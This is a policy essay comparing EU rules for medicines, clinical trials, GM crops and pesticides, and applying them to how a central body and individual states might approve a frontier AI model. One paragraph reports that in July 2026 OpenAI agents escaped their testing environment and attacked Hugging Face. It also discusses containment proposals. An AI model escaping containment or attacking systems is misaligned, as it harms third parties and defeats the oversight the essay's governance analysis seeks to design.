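Few disputes seem to reach EMA. The overview of human-medicine referrals in EMA's *Annexes 2025 annual report* takes up a single page. That is only a rough indication of how often states disagree, because the coordination group settles some cases earlier and companies can choose not to apply in a state they expect to be difficult.

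### Clinical trials

Some questions about a clinical trial should have the same answer in every country, such as whether the expected benefit justifies the risk to participants. Others depend on the hospital and the local law. The Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014) divides the application in roughly this way.

The company or university running the trial, called the sponsor, files one application and proposes a reporting state. That state leads the assessment of Part I, which covers the trial's expected benefits, its risks, the reliability of its data and the quality of the medicine. The other states comment during a joint review. Each state assesses Part II for its own territory, which covers informed consent, payments to participants, recruitment, data protection, insurance, and whether the investigators and hospitals are suitable.

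The reporting state has 10 days to check that the application is complete. Both parts of the assessment then run in parallel for up to 45 days, and each state has 5 more days to notify its single decision. The whole process takes up to 60 days if nobody has questions, and up to 106 if the application is incomplete and the states need further information. The reporting state can add 50 days to consult experts on gene therapies and some other complex products.

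If the reporting state finds Part I acceptable, another state may opt out on three grounds:

- participants would receive worse treatment than they would in its normal clinical practice;
- the trial would break its national law on certain cells or on products such as abortion drugs;
- it has concerns about participants' safety or the reliability of the data, which it already raised during the joint review.

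The last ground prevents a state that kept quiet during the review from raising a scientific objection at the end. A state can also refuse because Part II is unsatisfactory or because an ethics committee with national authority has given a negative opinion. A state that misses its decision deadline is bound by the Part I conclusion.

No European body arbitrates. When a state opts out, the trial loses its sites there but goes ahead elsewhere, and the sponsor can appeal under national law. A negative conclusion on Part I, however, counts as the conclusion of every state involved, so one reporting state can stop a trial across the Union even if the others would have allowed it. The sponsor can revise the trial and apply again.

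EMA reports about 200 new clinical trial applications a month between January 2023 and January 2025, about 80 of them for trials in more than one country. So the shared assessment affects about two applications in five. EMA also counts nearly 13,000 initial applications since the system opened in 2022 and more than 10,600 authorised trials. Some applications were still pending and sponsors withdraw others, so the difference between these totals isn't a refusal rate. The agency's annual figures don't show how often states opt out.

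### What the medicines reform changes

The EU has just rewritten its medicines law. The Council adopted the reform on 28 September 2026 (Mondaq, *A New Era For EU Pharma*, 2026), and Parliament gave final approval on 25 November (CaleaEuropeana.ro, *Reformă istorică în sectorul farmaceutic european*, 2026). Most of the rules apply only 24 months after the legislation enters into force (CaleaEuropeana.ro, *Pachetul farmaceutic al UE, aproape de adoptarea finală*, 2026), so the current procedures will run until at least late 2028.

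Under the reform, EMA's committee will have 180 days instead of 210 for the central route, and the agency will cut its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, according to EMA. Mondaq's *EU Pharma Package* blames the old timetable and paper-based processes for delaying patients' access compared with the United States. But the 30 days saved are only about 7% of the 2025 average. Shorter clock stops could save more time, and their length depends largely on how complete a company's application is and how fast the company replies.

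The EU appears to be keeping national assessment with recognition. The Commission's 2023 proposal kept the decentralised and mutual recognition procedures, the coordination group and the referral step, as EU Monitor's list of its articles (*Artikelen bij COM(2023)192*) shows. Pricing and reimbursement also stay national. However, the proposal would move one part of clinical trial assessment from the states to EMA's committee, which would assess the environmental risk of trial medicines that contain genetically modified organisms.

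A central approval lets a company sell a medicine everywhere but does not require it to, and a small or poor country may wait years for a launch. The reform also lets a state ask the company to supply enough of the medicine for the state's patients while it still has regulatory protection from competitors.

### Genetically modified crops

Many EU governments did not want their farmers to grow genetically modified crops that the EU's scientists considered safe. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses each crop, the Commission proposes a decision, and the member states vote, but they have rarely reached a qualified majority for or against.

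Before 2015, a state that wanted to ban an approved crop had to cite new evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Several did so for MON 810, an insect-resistant maize made by Monsanto, but EFSA did not accept their evidence. In 2009 the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, and the other governments voted the proposals down. Both countries had large organic sectors and publics hostile to such crops, but neither could legally cite these as reasons for a ban.

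Directive 2015/412 gave states a two-stage opt-out. While an application is pending, and no later than 45 days after receiving the scientific assessment, a state can ask for all or part of its territory to be excluded from the approval, without giving a reason. The exclusion takes effect unless the company insists on the wider territory within 30 days.

A state that misses this stage, or meets resistance from the company, can adopt its own ban on cultivation. The directive lists acceptable grounds:

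- environmental or agricultural policy;
- town and country planning, or land use;
- social and economic effects;
- keeping modified material out of other products;
- public policy, though only together with another ground.

The ban must be proportionate and must not discriminate, and its grounds must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. This reverses the rule for medicines, where a state can object only by disputing the assessment. The state sends a draft of the ban to the Commission and waits 75 days for comments, which it doesn't have to follow. After that, only a court can settle a dispute.

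During a transition period in 2015, member states could also ask to be excluded from existing approvals. Seventeen of the 28 did so, as did the regions of Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Monsanto did not contest the requests for MON 810, and the Commission wrote the exclusions into the approval in 2016. The opt-out covers only planting, so imports of approved products continued.

This ended most of the dispute over MON 810 but did not produce the agreement on new crops that some of the directive's supporters had hoped for. Pioneer had applied in 2001 for approval to cultivate another insect-resistant maize, 1507. In 2013 an EU court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. By the time the states voted again in 2017, any of them could have excluded its own territory, but there was still no qualified majority. The Commission could have approved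 the maize alone but did not, so its tie-breaking power did not settle the application.

### Pesticides

Pesticide law (Regulation 1107/2009) requires separate decisions on the active substance, which is the ingredient that kills the pest or weed, and on the product that farmers buy. This is because a substance's basic toxicity is the same in Finland and Greece, but the risk to a river or to bees depends on the mixture, the crop, the soil and the weather.

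For a new pesticide active substance, one state has 12 months to draft an assessment, or up to 18 if more data are needed. EFSA then invites comments from the other states and the public and publishes its conclusion. The Commission has six months to propose a decision, on which the states vote. The Commission says the whole process takes between two and a half and three and a half years. A first approval normally lasts up to 10 years, so the evidence comes up for review.

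Companies then apply for national approval of each product. The regulation divides the EU into northern, central and southern zones, and one state examines the product for the others in its zone. That state has 12 months, plus up to six more if data are missing. The others have 120 days to decide based on its assessment.

A state that is worried about local harm must first consider conditions, such as a wider unsprayed strip beside water. It may refuse the pesticide only if conditions won't control the risk and it has substantiated reasons, specific to its environment or farming, to think the risk unacceptable. It must explain the refusal to the company and the Commission. The company can challenge the refusal in a national court, and no European committee rules on the dispute.

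The weedkiller glyphosate shows how the two levels interact. In November 2023, EU member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewing its approval, so the Commission renewed it for ten years on its own authority. National governments still decide on individual glyphosate products, but they can't use that power as a general veto on the substance. Luxembourg had earlier withdrawn approval from all glyphosate products, but its courts annulled the ban, and the government lost its final appeal in 2023.

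The EU's Court of Justice gave states somewhat more room in 2024, when it held that a state need not follow the lead state's assessment if it has more reliable scientific data showing an unacceptable risk. That makes sense for safety, since an out-of-date assessment could otherwise bind the whole zone. It also means a company can't count on every state in the zone accepting the lead state's assessment.

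### What a designer has to settle

The table compares these arrangements. For pesticides it separates substances from products, because the rules differ.

| Arrangement | Central or shared decision | Main grounds for a state to differ | Who ends a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised medicines | Quality, safety, efficacy and approval | Price and payment; certain national bans; urgent protection of health or the environment | Commission, after a vote of the states |
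| Medicines assessed by one state | Scientific assessment | Potential serious risk to public health | Coordination group, then EMA's opinion and a Commission decision |
| Clinical trials | Benefits, risks and data (Part I) | Worse care than usual; certain national laws; safety or data concerns already raised; local matters (Part II) | Nobody centrally; the state drops out and the sponsor may appeal |
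| GM crops | Safety and approval | No reason needed at first; later, policy grounds that don't contradict the risk assessment | The company's consent, or a court |
| Pesticide substances | Approval of the ingredient | None for a general ban | Commission, after a vote of the states |
| Pesticide products | Assessment for a zone | Unacceptable risk under local conditions | National courts |

What is decided centrally depends partly on which facts vary from place to place. The clinical trials rules divide decisions fairly well, since a national ethics committee knows more about a hospital in its own country than a distant agency does. States, however, keep control of medicine prices because they pay for the medicines, so a single approval does not give patients equal access.

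The permitted grounds for refusal affect how honest states are about their reasons. If the law accepts only safety arguments, a government with an economic or ethical objection has an incentive to present it as scientific, as seems to have happened with MON 810. Broader grounds remove that incentive but can leave the central approval with little practical effect, as they did for MON 810 in most of Europe. Medicines regulators probably manage with a narrow ground because they share scientific standards and largely agree about the purpose of a medicine. The same rule could fail among governments that disagree about whether they want the product.

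Binding arbitration preserves a common market, but it takes time and forces the losing state to accept a product it considers unsafe. Letting a dissenting state opt out is quicker, and it works for clinical trials because hospitals elsewhere can continue without that state's patients and a trial in Spain does not expose anyone in Sweden to its risks. Pollen from crops and rivers polluted by pesticides cross borders more easily, so refusing a crop or pesticide protects a state less.

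A designer also has to decide whether states may be more permissive than the centre. EU law allows this in emergencies. The Council of the EU's 2026 compromise text for the new medicines directive would let a state temporarily authorise an unapproved medicine to counter the spread of a disease or toxic agent. Britain used the existing version of this power to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, while EU law still applied there and before EMA had finished its review.

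Pesticide law has a similar exception, which lasts up to 120 days and applies when a danger to crops can't be contained by any other reasonable means. After the EU banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2018 because of the risk to bees, several governments repeatedly used the exception over about four years to let farmers sow sugar beet seed treated with them. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that states could not use the exception for seed treatments that the EU had expressly banned.

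## Which parts of the decision on an AI model belong to a central body and which to states

The EU can combine central and national decisions because its members share courts, a Commission that can break a deadlock and a market that few of them want to leave. The wider group of countries where developers want to release frontier models has nothing comparable. These countries would have to create a central body or give the job to an existing one, so it matters which decisions need to be made centrally.

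### The argument for central clearance

The case for a central body has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most severe harms from a frontier model can cross borders.
2. One permissive state can therefore expose all the others.
3. Few people can evaluate a frontier model properly.
4. So states should pool the assessment of a model's hazards.

The first premise holds for the harms that worry governments most. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could use AI to design a biological agent in one country and release it in another, and that AI-written phishing emails can target people anywhere. In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the same reason for supporting international oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

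In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. The attack could have worked just as well across a border. But it happened during testing, so a rule that covered only release would have applied too late.

Many other harms stay inside one country. If a model gives tenants bad legal advice or misreads benefit claims, the victims live under one legal system, which experts in other countries may not know. Trager and colleagues accept this. They see public safety as the area where states' interests overlap most, and in other areas they would let national policies reflect different values.

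How much one permissive state exposes the others depends on how the model is released. If a state is lax about a hosted model, the developer can still close the accounts of people who misuse it. But if the developer's home state lets it publish the weights, every country is exposed at once.

Suppose a developer could publish M's weights from any of ten states, and each state's regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them allows it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single regulator with the same error rate, whose refusal bound all ten states, would wrongly allow it 5% of the time. Real regulators look at much of the same evidence, so their mistakes would overlap and the gap would be smaller. The gap also shrinks if few states have authority over the developer. With three states, the chance that at least one wrongly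 allows publication is about 14%.

However, testing M centrally does not stop a permissive state from ignoring the result. The second premise supports minimum rules that bind every state, while the shortage of evaluators supports shared testing. A treaty could provide either without the other.

Evaluators seem to be scarce. In 2023 Trager and colleagues found that the expertise needed to write standards lay largely in a few private organisations, and they thought that smaller or less developed states could not maintain agencies able to monitor AI firms. More evaluators exist now, but still very few for a world of nearly 200 countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists public AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, along with six private evaluators.

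Access to models may limit testing even more than staffing does. The deepest tests need a model's weights or a view of its internal workings, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own jurisdiction, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Until 11 October 2026, the US government was blocking American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, CNA reports. Britain had the evaluators but still needed US consent. A central body would have the same problem unless the developers' home states had promised it access.

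Even good evaluators can only find out so much. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. If he is right, pooled tests would settle the cases where a model fails, but states could still disagree about what to make of a pass.

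Pooling clearly improves security, because every extra team with access to M's weights is another possible source of a leak. Its main drawback is that a single mistake affects every state. A central body could make such a mistake less likely by having two teams test M separately, which would still expose the weights to far fewer people than a separate test in each country.

### The argument for national decisions

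Some of what a regulator needs to know about M differs from country to country. The EU, the United States and China approach privacy differently, for instance, so the same service could be lawful in State A and unlawful in State C. Language also matters. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports an EU warning that models trained mainly on a few languages can be less accurate and more expensive for speakers of other languages.

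Countries also differ in how exposed they are. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, the Dutch government's answers to parliamentary questions, Aerdts (2026) warned of a growing gap between organisations with good computer security and those without. Attackers with advanced models can find and exploit a flaw much faster, so an organisation that still installs security updates by hand becomes relatively more vulnerable. A country with many such hospitals and water companies is more at risk from M than one with few.

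Two countries might reasonably make different choices given the same facts. One with a severe shortage of doctors may accept more risk in return for medical help from M. Its voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but they have little control over an international agency.

Democratic accountability is a strong reason to leave the choice to each state when the people who accept a risk are the ones who bear it. It is a much weaker reason when the harm can cross borders. If B's voters accept a higher chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, people in C share the danger without having had a vote.

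States may also distrust a body that one power dominates, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models gave them a concrete reason. Aerdts confirmed that the Dutch government had no advance notice of the American decision and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. Four days after the shutdown, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the Dutch parliament declare that access to AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. However, the Dutch government expected that losing one model would have little effect on competitiveness, because good alternatives remained.

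Trager and colleagues think an international body would be hard to govern because the major powers have diverging interests in AI regulation. Some might use its inspections to learn about rivals' technology. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a voice. This could persuade the United States and China to join, but it would do little to reassure countries that already fear American dominance.

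The June suspension, however, was a national decision, and the Netherlands had no say in it because no shared rules applied. A central body might have given other countries a hearing, but it could have guaranteed them access only if the United States had also given up some of its power to cut them off.

### Sorting the questions about model M

A central body is well suited to questions that have the same answer everywhere, particularly when answering them requires rare skills or sensitive access. Questions that depend on local conditions, or that affect only one country's residents, are better left to the states.

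| Question about M | Who should answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can M help someone make a pathogen or break into computer systems? | Central body | M's abilities are much the same everywhere, and testing them takes rare expertise |
| How easily can users get around its safeguards? | Central body, with local tests | The safeguards are shared, but users' languages and methods differ |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Central standard, local inspection | A theft anywhere affects everyone, but inspectors must visit the computers |
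| Does the service comply with privacy, consumer and speech law? | States | The laws differ |
| May courts, schools or hospitals use M? | States | The state is responsible for these services |
| Which infrastructure is exposed to attacks with M's help? | States | Only they know how well their systems are protected |

Several questions don't belong clearly to either the central body or the states. Safeguards that work well in English may miss the same harmful request in a language the developer rarely tested. B has no evaluators who could run a full assessment of M, but its people speak the local language. They could write test questions for the central evaluators, so that a safeguard failure in B's language counts against M everywhere. That would also protect other countries, since an attacker there can translate a request into B's language.

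A's inspectors cannot oversee the security of the weights alone. If the developer serves M from a data centre in B, a copy of the weights is stored there, and a thief will look for the weakest site. Security audits are more established than tests of models. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal to let private auditors carry out these audits under public supervision.

Exposed infrastructure is a harder case because each state's exposure is different, but a state cannot protect itself by refusing the model alone. Suppose M can find flaws in software that hospitals use in all three states, and A's hospitals have repaired them before the launch but B's have not. Refusing M in B does not protect B's hospitals, since an attacker can use the model from A, so B needs a say in the launch date everywhere. One option is to let any state ask the central body for a short delay, with evidence of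 what it still has to repair and how long this will take. Without strict limits, a state could use such requests to hold back a foreign competitor.

The most political question is how much risk of cross-border harm to accept. If each state sets its own level, the most tolerant one effectively sets it for all. A sensible rule would make a central refusal binding and leave each state free to refuse a model that the central body has cleared. The EU's clinical trial rules work roughly this way. The drawback is that a mistaken central refusal would deprive every country of the model. That loss may be too great in borderline cases for a hosted service, but it is easier to justify for published weights, which nobody can recall.

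Changes after approval are also hard to assign. If a company in B retrains M to be better at chemistry, B's regulator is likely to hear about it first, but the new risk affects everyone. B's regulator could handle ordinary changes and send the central body any change that might add a dangerous skill or weaken a safeguard.

Military use will probably stay outside any shared system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national AI frameworks often exclude defence and national security. Separate rules, frequently unpublished, govern those areas. A central refusal might therefore keep M from the public in all three states while A's armed forces continued to use it.

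### What a national refusal achieves

Suppose the central body clears M and C refuses it. C can order the developer not to offer hosted access to customers on its territory. The developer can comply by blocking connections from C and rejecting local payment methods. This is easier than checking users' nationality, which the American directive of June 2026 required. Some users will evade the block with a foreign account or a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. But most businesses and public bodies will comply because of their contracts, auditors and reputations.

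A refusal can therefore prevent much of the harm from ordinary use in C, such as bad advice to consumers or unlawful handling of their data. It also gives C some bargaining power. If C is a large market, the developer may improve M's safeguards to win approval, and customers elsewhere may benefit. A small country has less influence, since the developer can do without its market.

Once the weights are public, C can still ban companies from selling services based on M, forbid public bodies from using it and order local data centres not to run it. These measures have some effect, because a large model needs expensive hardware to run well. But they do not remove copies that people have already downloaded, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. People who want to use M for a crime are also the least likely to obey the ban.

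Refusing a model gives a state almost no protection against harm launched from abroad. An attacker in B can use M against a hospital in C whether or not C has approved the model. Refusal may even make C less safe by keeping M from the people who defend its computer systems. Aerdts cites independent research suggesting that other models can find many software flaws, so defenders often do not need a frontier model. Over time, however, companies without access may become less able to find and repair flaws themselves.

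C would do more for its safety by influencing the decision in A, where the developer is based, and the decision to publish the weights. It could do this through a treaty, trade measures or a central body with the power to refuse.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed their 2023 plan around trade measures. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that certifies states, and leaves the regulation of firms and models to national authorities. Their precedents include the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The plan covers civilian AI only and works as follows:

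1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. The IAIO checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those states.
4. To keep its own certificate, a state may have to maintain these trade bans in its domestic law.

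The fourth step would make enforcement automatic. Punishing a treaty violation usually requires some government to act first and bear the burden, so each government has a reason to leave it to the others. Under this step, the bans would already be law, and states would need to act together to avoid applying them.

In one version of the standards, states would have to license frontier models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, firms that use more than a set amount of computation to train models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A state without its own inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf.

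A's regulator would therefore approve or refuse M, and the IAIO would judge only A's regulatory system. This keeps a foreign agency away from the developer's secrets, which makes the plan easier for A to accept. But B and C would have no direct way to challenge a bad decision on M. They could only argue that A's whole system has become inadequate, which is far too broad a challenge for a dispute over one model.

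The threat would also be hard to carry out against a country that leads in AI. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to stop importing goods made with American AI, and many of them have no equivalent supplier. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that the departure of a key state could unravel the stronger version of the agreement. They suggest that a small group of countries could start the agreement and expand it later. The plan seems more useful for keeping developers from moving to lax countries than for restraining the leading countries.

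### A treaty to pause development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow intervention before a model was ready for release. Public AI safety institutes would set a threshold of training computation, for which earlier proposals had suggested 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to their internal workings. Auditors, possibly private ones, would examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused.

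The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and, according to the proposal, needs both the United States and China to be effective. It includes a power to stop a model's development, with the institutes judging the risk and the states enforcing the pause, but it creates no licence to release a model.

The proposal does not make clear whether development should stop when the institutes cannot establish whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which could easily happen with today's tests. The institutes should be "convinced" that the model poses no such risk, which suggests that development should stop. But the duty to pause arises when they determine that the model does pose one, which suggests that development may continue. The proposal also does not specify what happens when institutes disagree. In practice, A's institute would have great influence over the decision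 on M, since it might be the only one with full access.

### Agencies that would approve models directly

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty among all UN members and an international agency that approves both deployments and large training runs. This is full central clearance, because M could not lawfully be sold anywhere without the agency's agreement.

The group's tests for approval are very strict. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety, and could deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so the first test would now apply to every frontier model. The second appears to bar any model with a dangerous skill, even if it has strong safeguards. M would fail this test if it were good at finding software flaws, even though security teams need that skill.

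Other plans reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would also make a central institution the developer. One of them, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, would allow models trained with more than 10^23 operations only in a joint international laboratory and prohibit those above 2.5 × 10^25. States could still refuse a model under such a treaty, but the main conflict would be over who controlled the laboratory.

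Researchers who favour looser cooperation think binding agreements of this kind are infeasible in the near future, because the United States, China and the EU compete and regulate differently. Scholefield and colleagues cite Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who expected short-term progress to consist of declarations and non-binding agreements. Governments' actions in autumn 2026 fit that forecast well.

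### The declarations of autumn 2026

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The version the Dutch government published a day later lists 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

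The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

None of this amounts to approval, because a duty to test does not establish who may stop a model that tests badly, and a meeting of states has no effect on a launch unless the states have agreed beforehand what the meeting can decide. The statement is not binding and sets neither thresholds nor a testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

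On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower task. According to CNA, their letter proposes that the body set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. This isolation requirement would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, which release approval would miss. But the body would not decide whether a model that had stayed contained could be sold.

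The Paris call of 9 November comes closer to the division of work in the table above. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies and four civil society representatives. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies are to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised.

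Evaluation would therefore become more centralized while authority remained national, although in the three EU countries the Commission holds the strongest powers over frontier models. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies also agreed to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong, but that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce these promises.

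Another weakness is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but their home government did not, and neither did Google, Meta or China. The six governments can influence what these companies offer in their own markets, but they have no authority over whether an American developer publishes a model's weights.

### The industry's own body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays this from The Information and has not verified it independently. The authority would reportedly set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

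The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerage firms. FINRA can punish its members effectively because US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises its work. The planned authority would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision, and reports do not say how it could enforce its standards. Its members could agree to withhold any AI model that failed a test, which would work like approval as long as they kept to the agreement, but a developer that expected to fail could leave or never join.

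| Proposal | What the new arrangement would do | Power to approve M's release? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Certify states, which regulate their own developers | Not internationally; national regulators would have it under the licensing version |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Test models during development and require states to pause dangerous ones | No release licence, but a real power to stop development |
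| PauseAI's international agency | Approve training runs and deployments | Yes |
| September call | Explore an institution for standards, verification and meetings of states | No |
| October scientists' letter | Set containment standards and keep an incident registry | No |
| Paris call | Share evaluation methods and results | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Set industry standards and certify auditors | None announced |

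## What happens in law when a regulator misses its deadline

The authority responsible for approving model M, whether a central body or the regulator in State B, may fail to decide in time. It may be short of staff, caught in a political dispute or still waiting for test results. Legislators have dealt with this in several ways, and some of their rules allow a product onto the market without anyone having decided to approve it.

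### Five rules for a regulator's silence

Under deemed approval, an applicant gets its approval if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, is a broad example that covers businesses such as builders, hotels and estate agents. Article 13 requires national authorities to set a period for deciding on applications and publish it in advance. If an authority has not responded by the end of that period, the law treats the authorisation as granted. The authority must also state this when it acknowledges the application.

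A state may choose a different rule if overriding reasons of public interest justify it. These include the legitimate interests of third parties, such as neighbours, and the directive's definition also lists public safety, public health and the environment. Deemed approval is therefore the normal rule for ordinary trades, but a state can usually require an express decision on something dangerous.

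When a waiting period ends, the applicant is also free to go ahead, but has no approval. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 imposes one on large American mergers. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. After that they may complete the deal unless an agency has asked for more information or a court has stopped them. The Act expressly allows the agencies to sue later, so the companies can still be ordered to undo the merger.

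American drug trials follow a similar rule. A company sends its plans to the FDA and may start giving the drug to people 30 days later, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can also impose a hold after the trial has begun. It is supposed to answer a request to lift the hold within 30 days, but the trial can't resume until the FDA agrees, even if the agency misses that deadline.

If a regulator changes its mind after a deemed approval, it must revoke the approval, and the holder can defend it in court. When a waiting period ends, the regulator has the same powers as before. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 is neither a deemed approval nor a waiting period, because no law requires a developer to wait for it to end.

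Deemed refusal protects the public from an unexamined product and gives the applicant a way to challenge the delay. In England, a local council normally has eight weeks to decide on a planning application, or 13 for a major development. If it misses the deadline, the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets the applicant appeal to the government as if the council had refused. But the applicant has no written reasons to answer, and the appeal may have to start from the beginning.

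Some deadlines have no legal effect when a regulator misses them. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees and in return has agreed to goals for the speed of its reviews. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of filing them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. If a review takes longer, the company still has no right to sell the drug until the agency approves it. Studies of drug deadlines have found that the goals can nevertheless influence reviewers.

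A company still waiting after the deadline can ask a court to order a decision. This may not help much, because the court will usually leave the content of the decision to the regulator. Pioneer's court victory over its maize, for example, did not lead to an approval.

The last rule requires a shared assessment, such as Part I of a clinical trial application. Under Article 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), a state that misses its deadline is bound by the Part I conclusion. This ensures that at least one regulator has examined the science, which deemed approval does not. But the state that missed its deadline also seems to lose its chance to refuse the trial over the local matters in Part II, such as consent and insurance. That is hard to reconcile with Article 4, which requires both scientific and ethical review of every trial.

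Suppose B's regulator has 90 days to decide on M and does not answer. The table shows what each rule would mean for the developer.

| Rule | Example | Position of M in State B after day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | EU Services Directive | The developer has an approval, which B would have to revoke |
| Waiting period | US mergers and drug trials | The developer may release M but has no approval, and B can still act against it |
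| Deemed refusal | English planning law | The developer may not release M but can appeal |
| Target with no legal effect | US drug review goals | The developer may not release M and has no refusal to appeal against |
| Adoption of the central conclusion | EU clinical trials | The central body's conclusion becomes B's decision |

### Clock stops

A 90-day review can take much longer than 90 days, because the clock may start late, stop or restart. Suppose B's regulator asks for another test of M on day 80, and the developer needs 40 days to run it. If the clock stops during the test, the regulator has 10 days left afterwards and must decide by day 130. If the new results start a new 90-day period, the regulator has until day 210.

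A regulator therefore benefits considerably from the power to decide when a file is complete. Under the Services Directive, the period starts only once the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority may then extend it once, for a limited time, if the case is complex. It must explain the extension and notify the applicant before the original period ends.

The clinical trials rules limit both sides more tightly. When a state asks for more information on Part II, the sponsor has at most 12 days to reply, and the state then has at most 19 days to finish its assessment. If the sponsor misses its deadline, the application lapses in that state, according to Article 7 of the European Union regulation.

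Under the European Union rules, when a sponsor wants to make a substantial change to the part of a clinical trial that the states assess together, the reporting state has a fixed period to say whether the file is complete. If it says nothing, the rules treat the file as complete and the review goes ahead. This stops a regulator from gaining time by noticing a missing document late.

These periods may change. A 2026 Council of the EU working paper sets out amendments to the regulation that the Commission proposed in December 2025.

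In American merger reviews, the companies have more control over the timing. If an agency makes a "second request" for documents, the wait usually lasts until 30 days after the companies have complied, so its length depends largely on how fast they work. A buyer can also withdraw its notification and file it again, which gives the agency another 30 days. Companies do this when they think the agency will decide against a second request if it has a little more time.

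Short limits suit files that consist mostly of existing documents, but they are harder to meet when an answer needs a new experiment. A developer could send B a missing security policy within 12 days, but might need much longer to find out whether M's safeguards withstand a new kind of attack. A short limit would then push the regulator to refuse, or to decide without the result.

### Thalidomide and the end of automatic clearance for American drugs

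In 1937, a company in Tennessee dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the medicine's safety.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to submit an application with evidence that a new drug was safe, and the application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA acted. The FDA could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day while it investigated, or refuse the application after giving the company a chance to be heard. This was a default-grant rule, meaning that release becomes lawful if the regulator does nothing.

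In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The drug had been sold as a sedative in West Germany since 1957, and doctors in many countries considered it unusually safe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month before.

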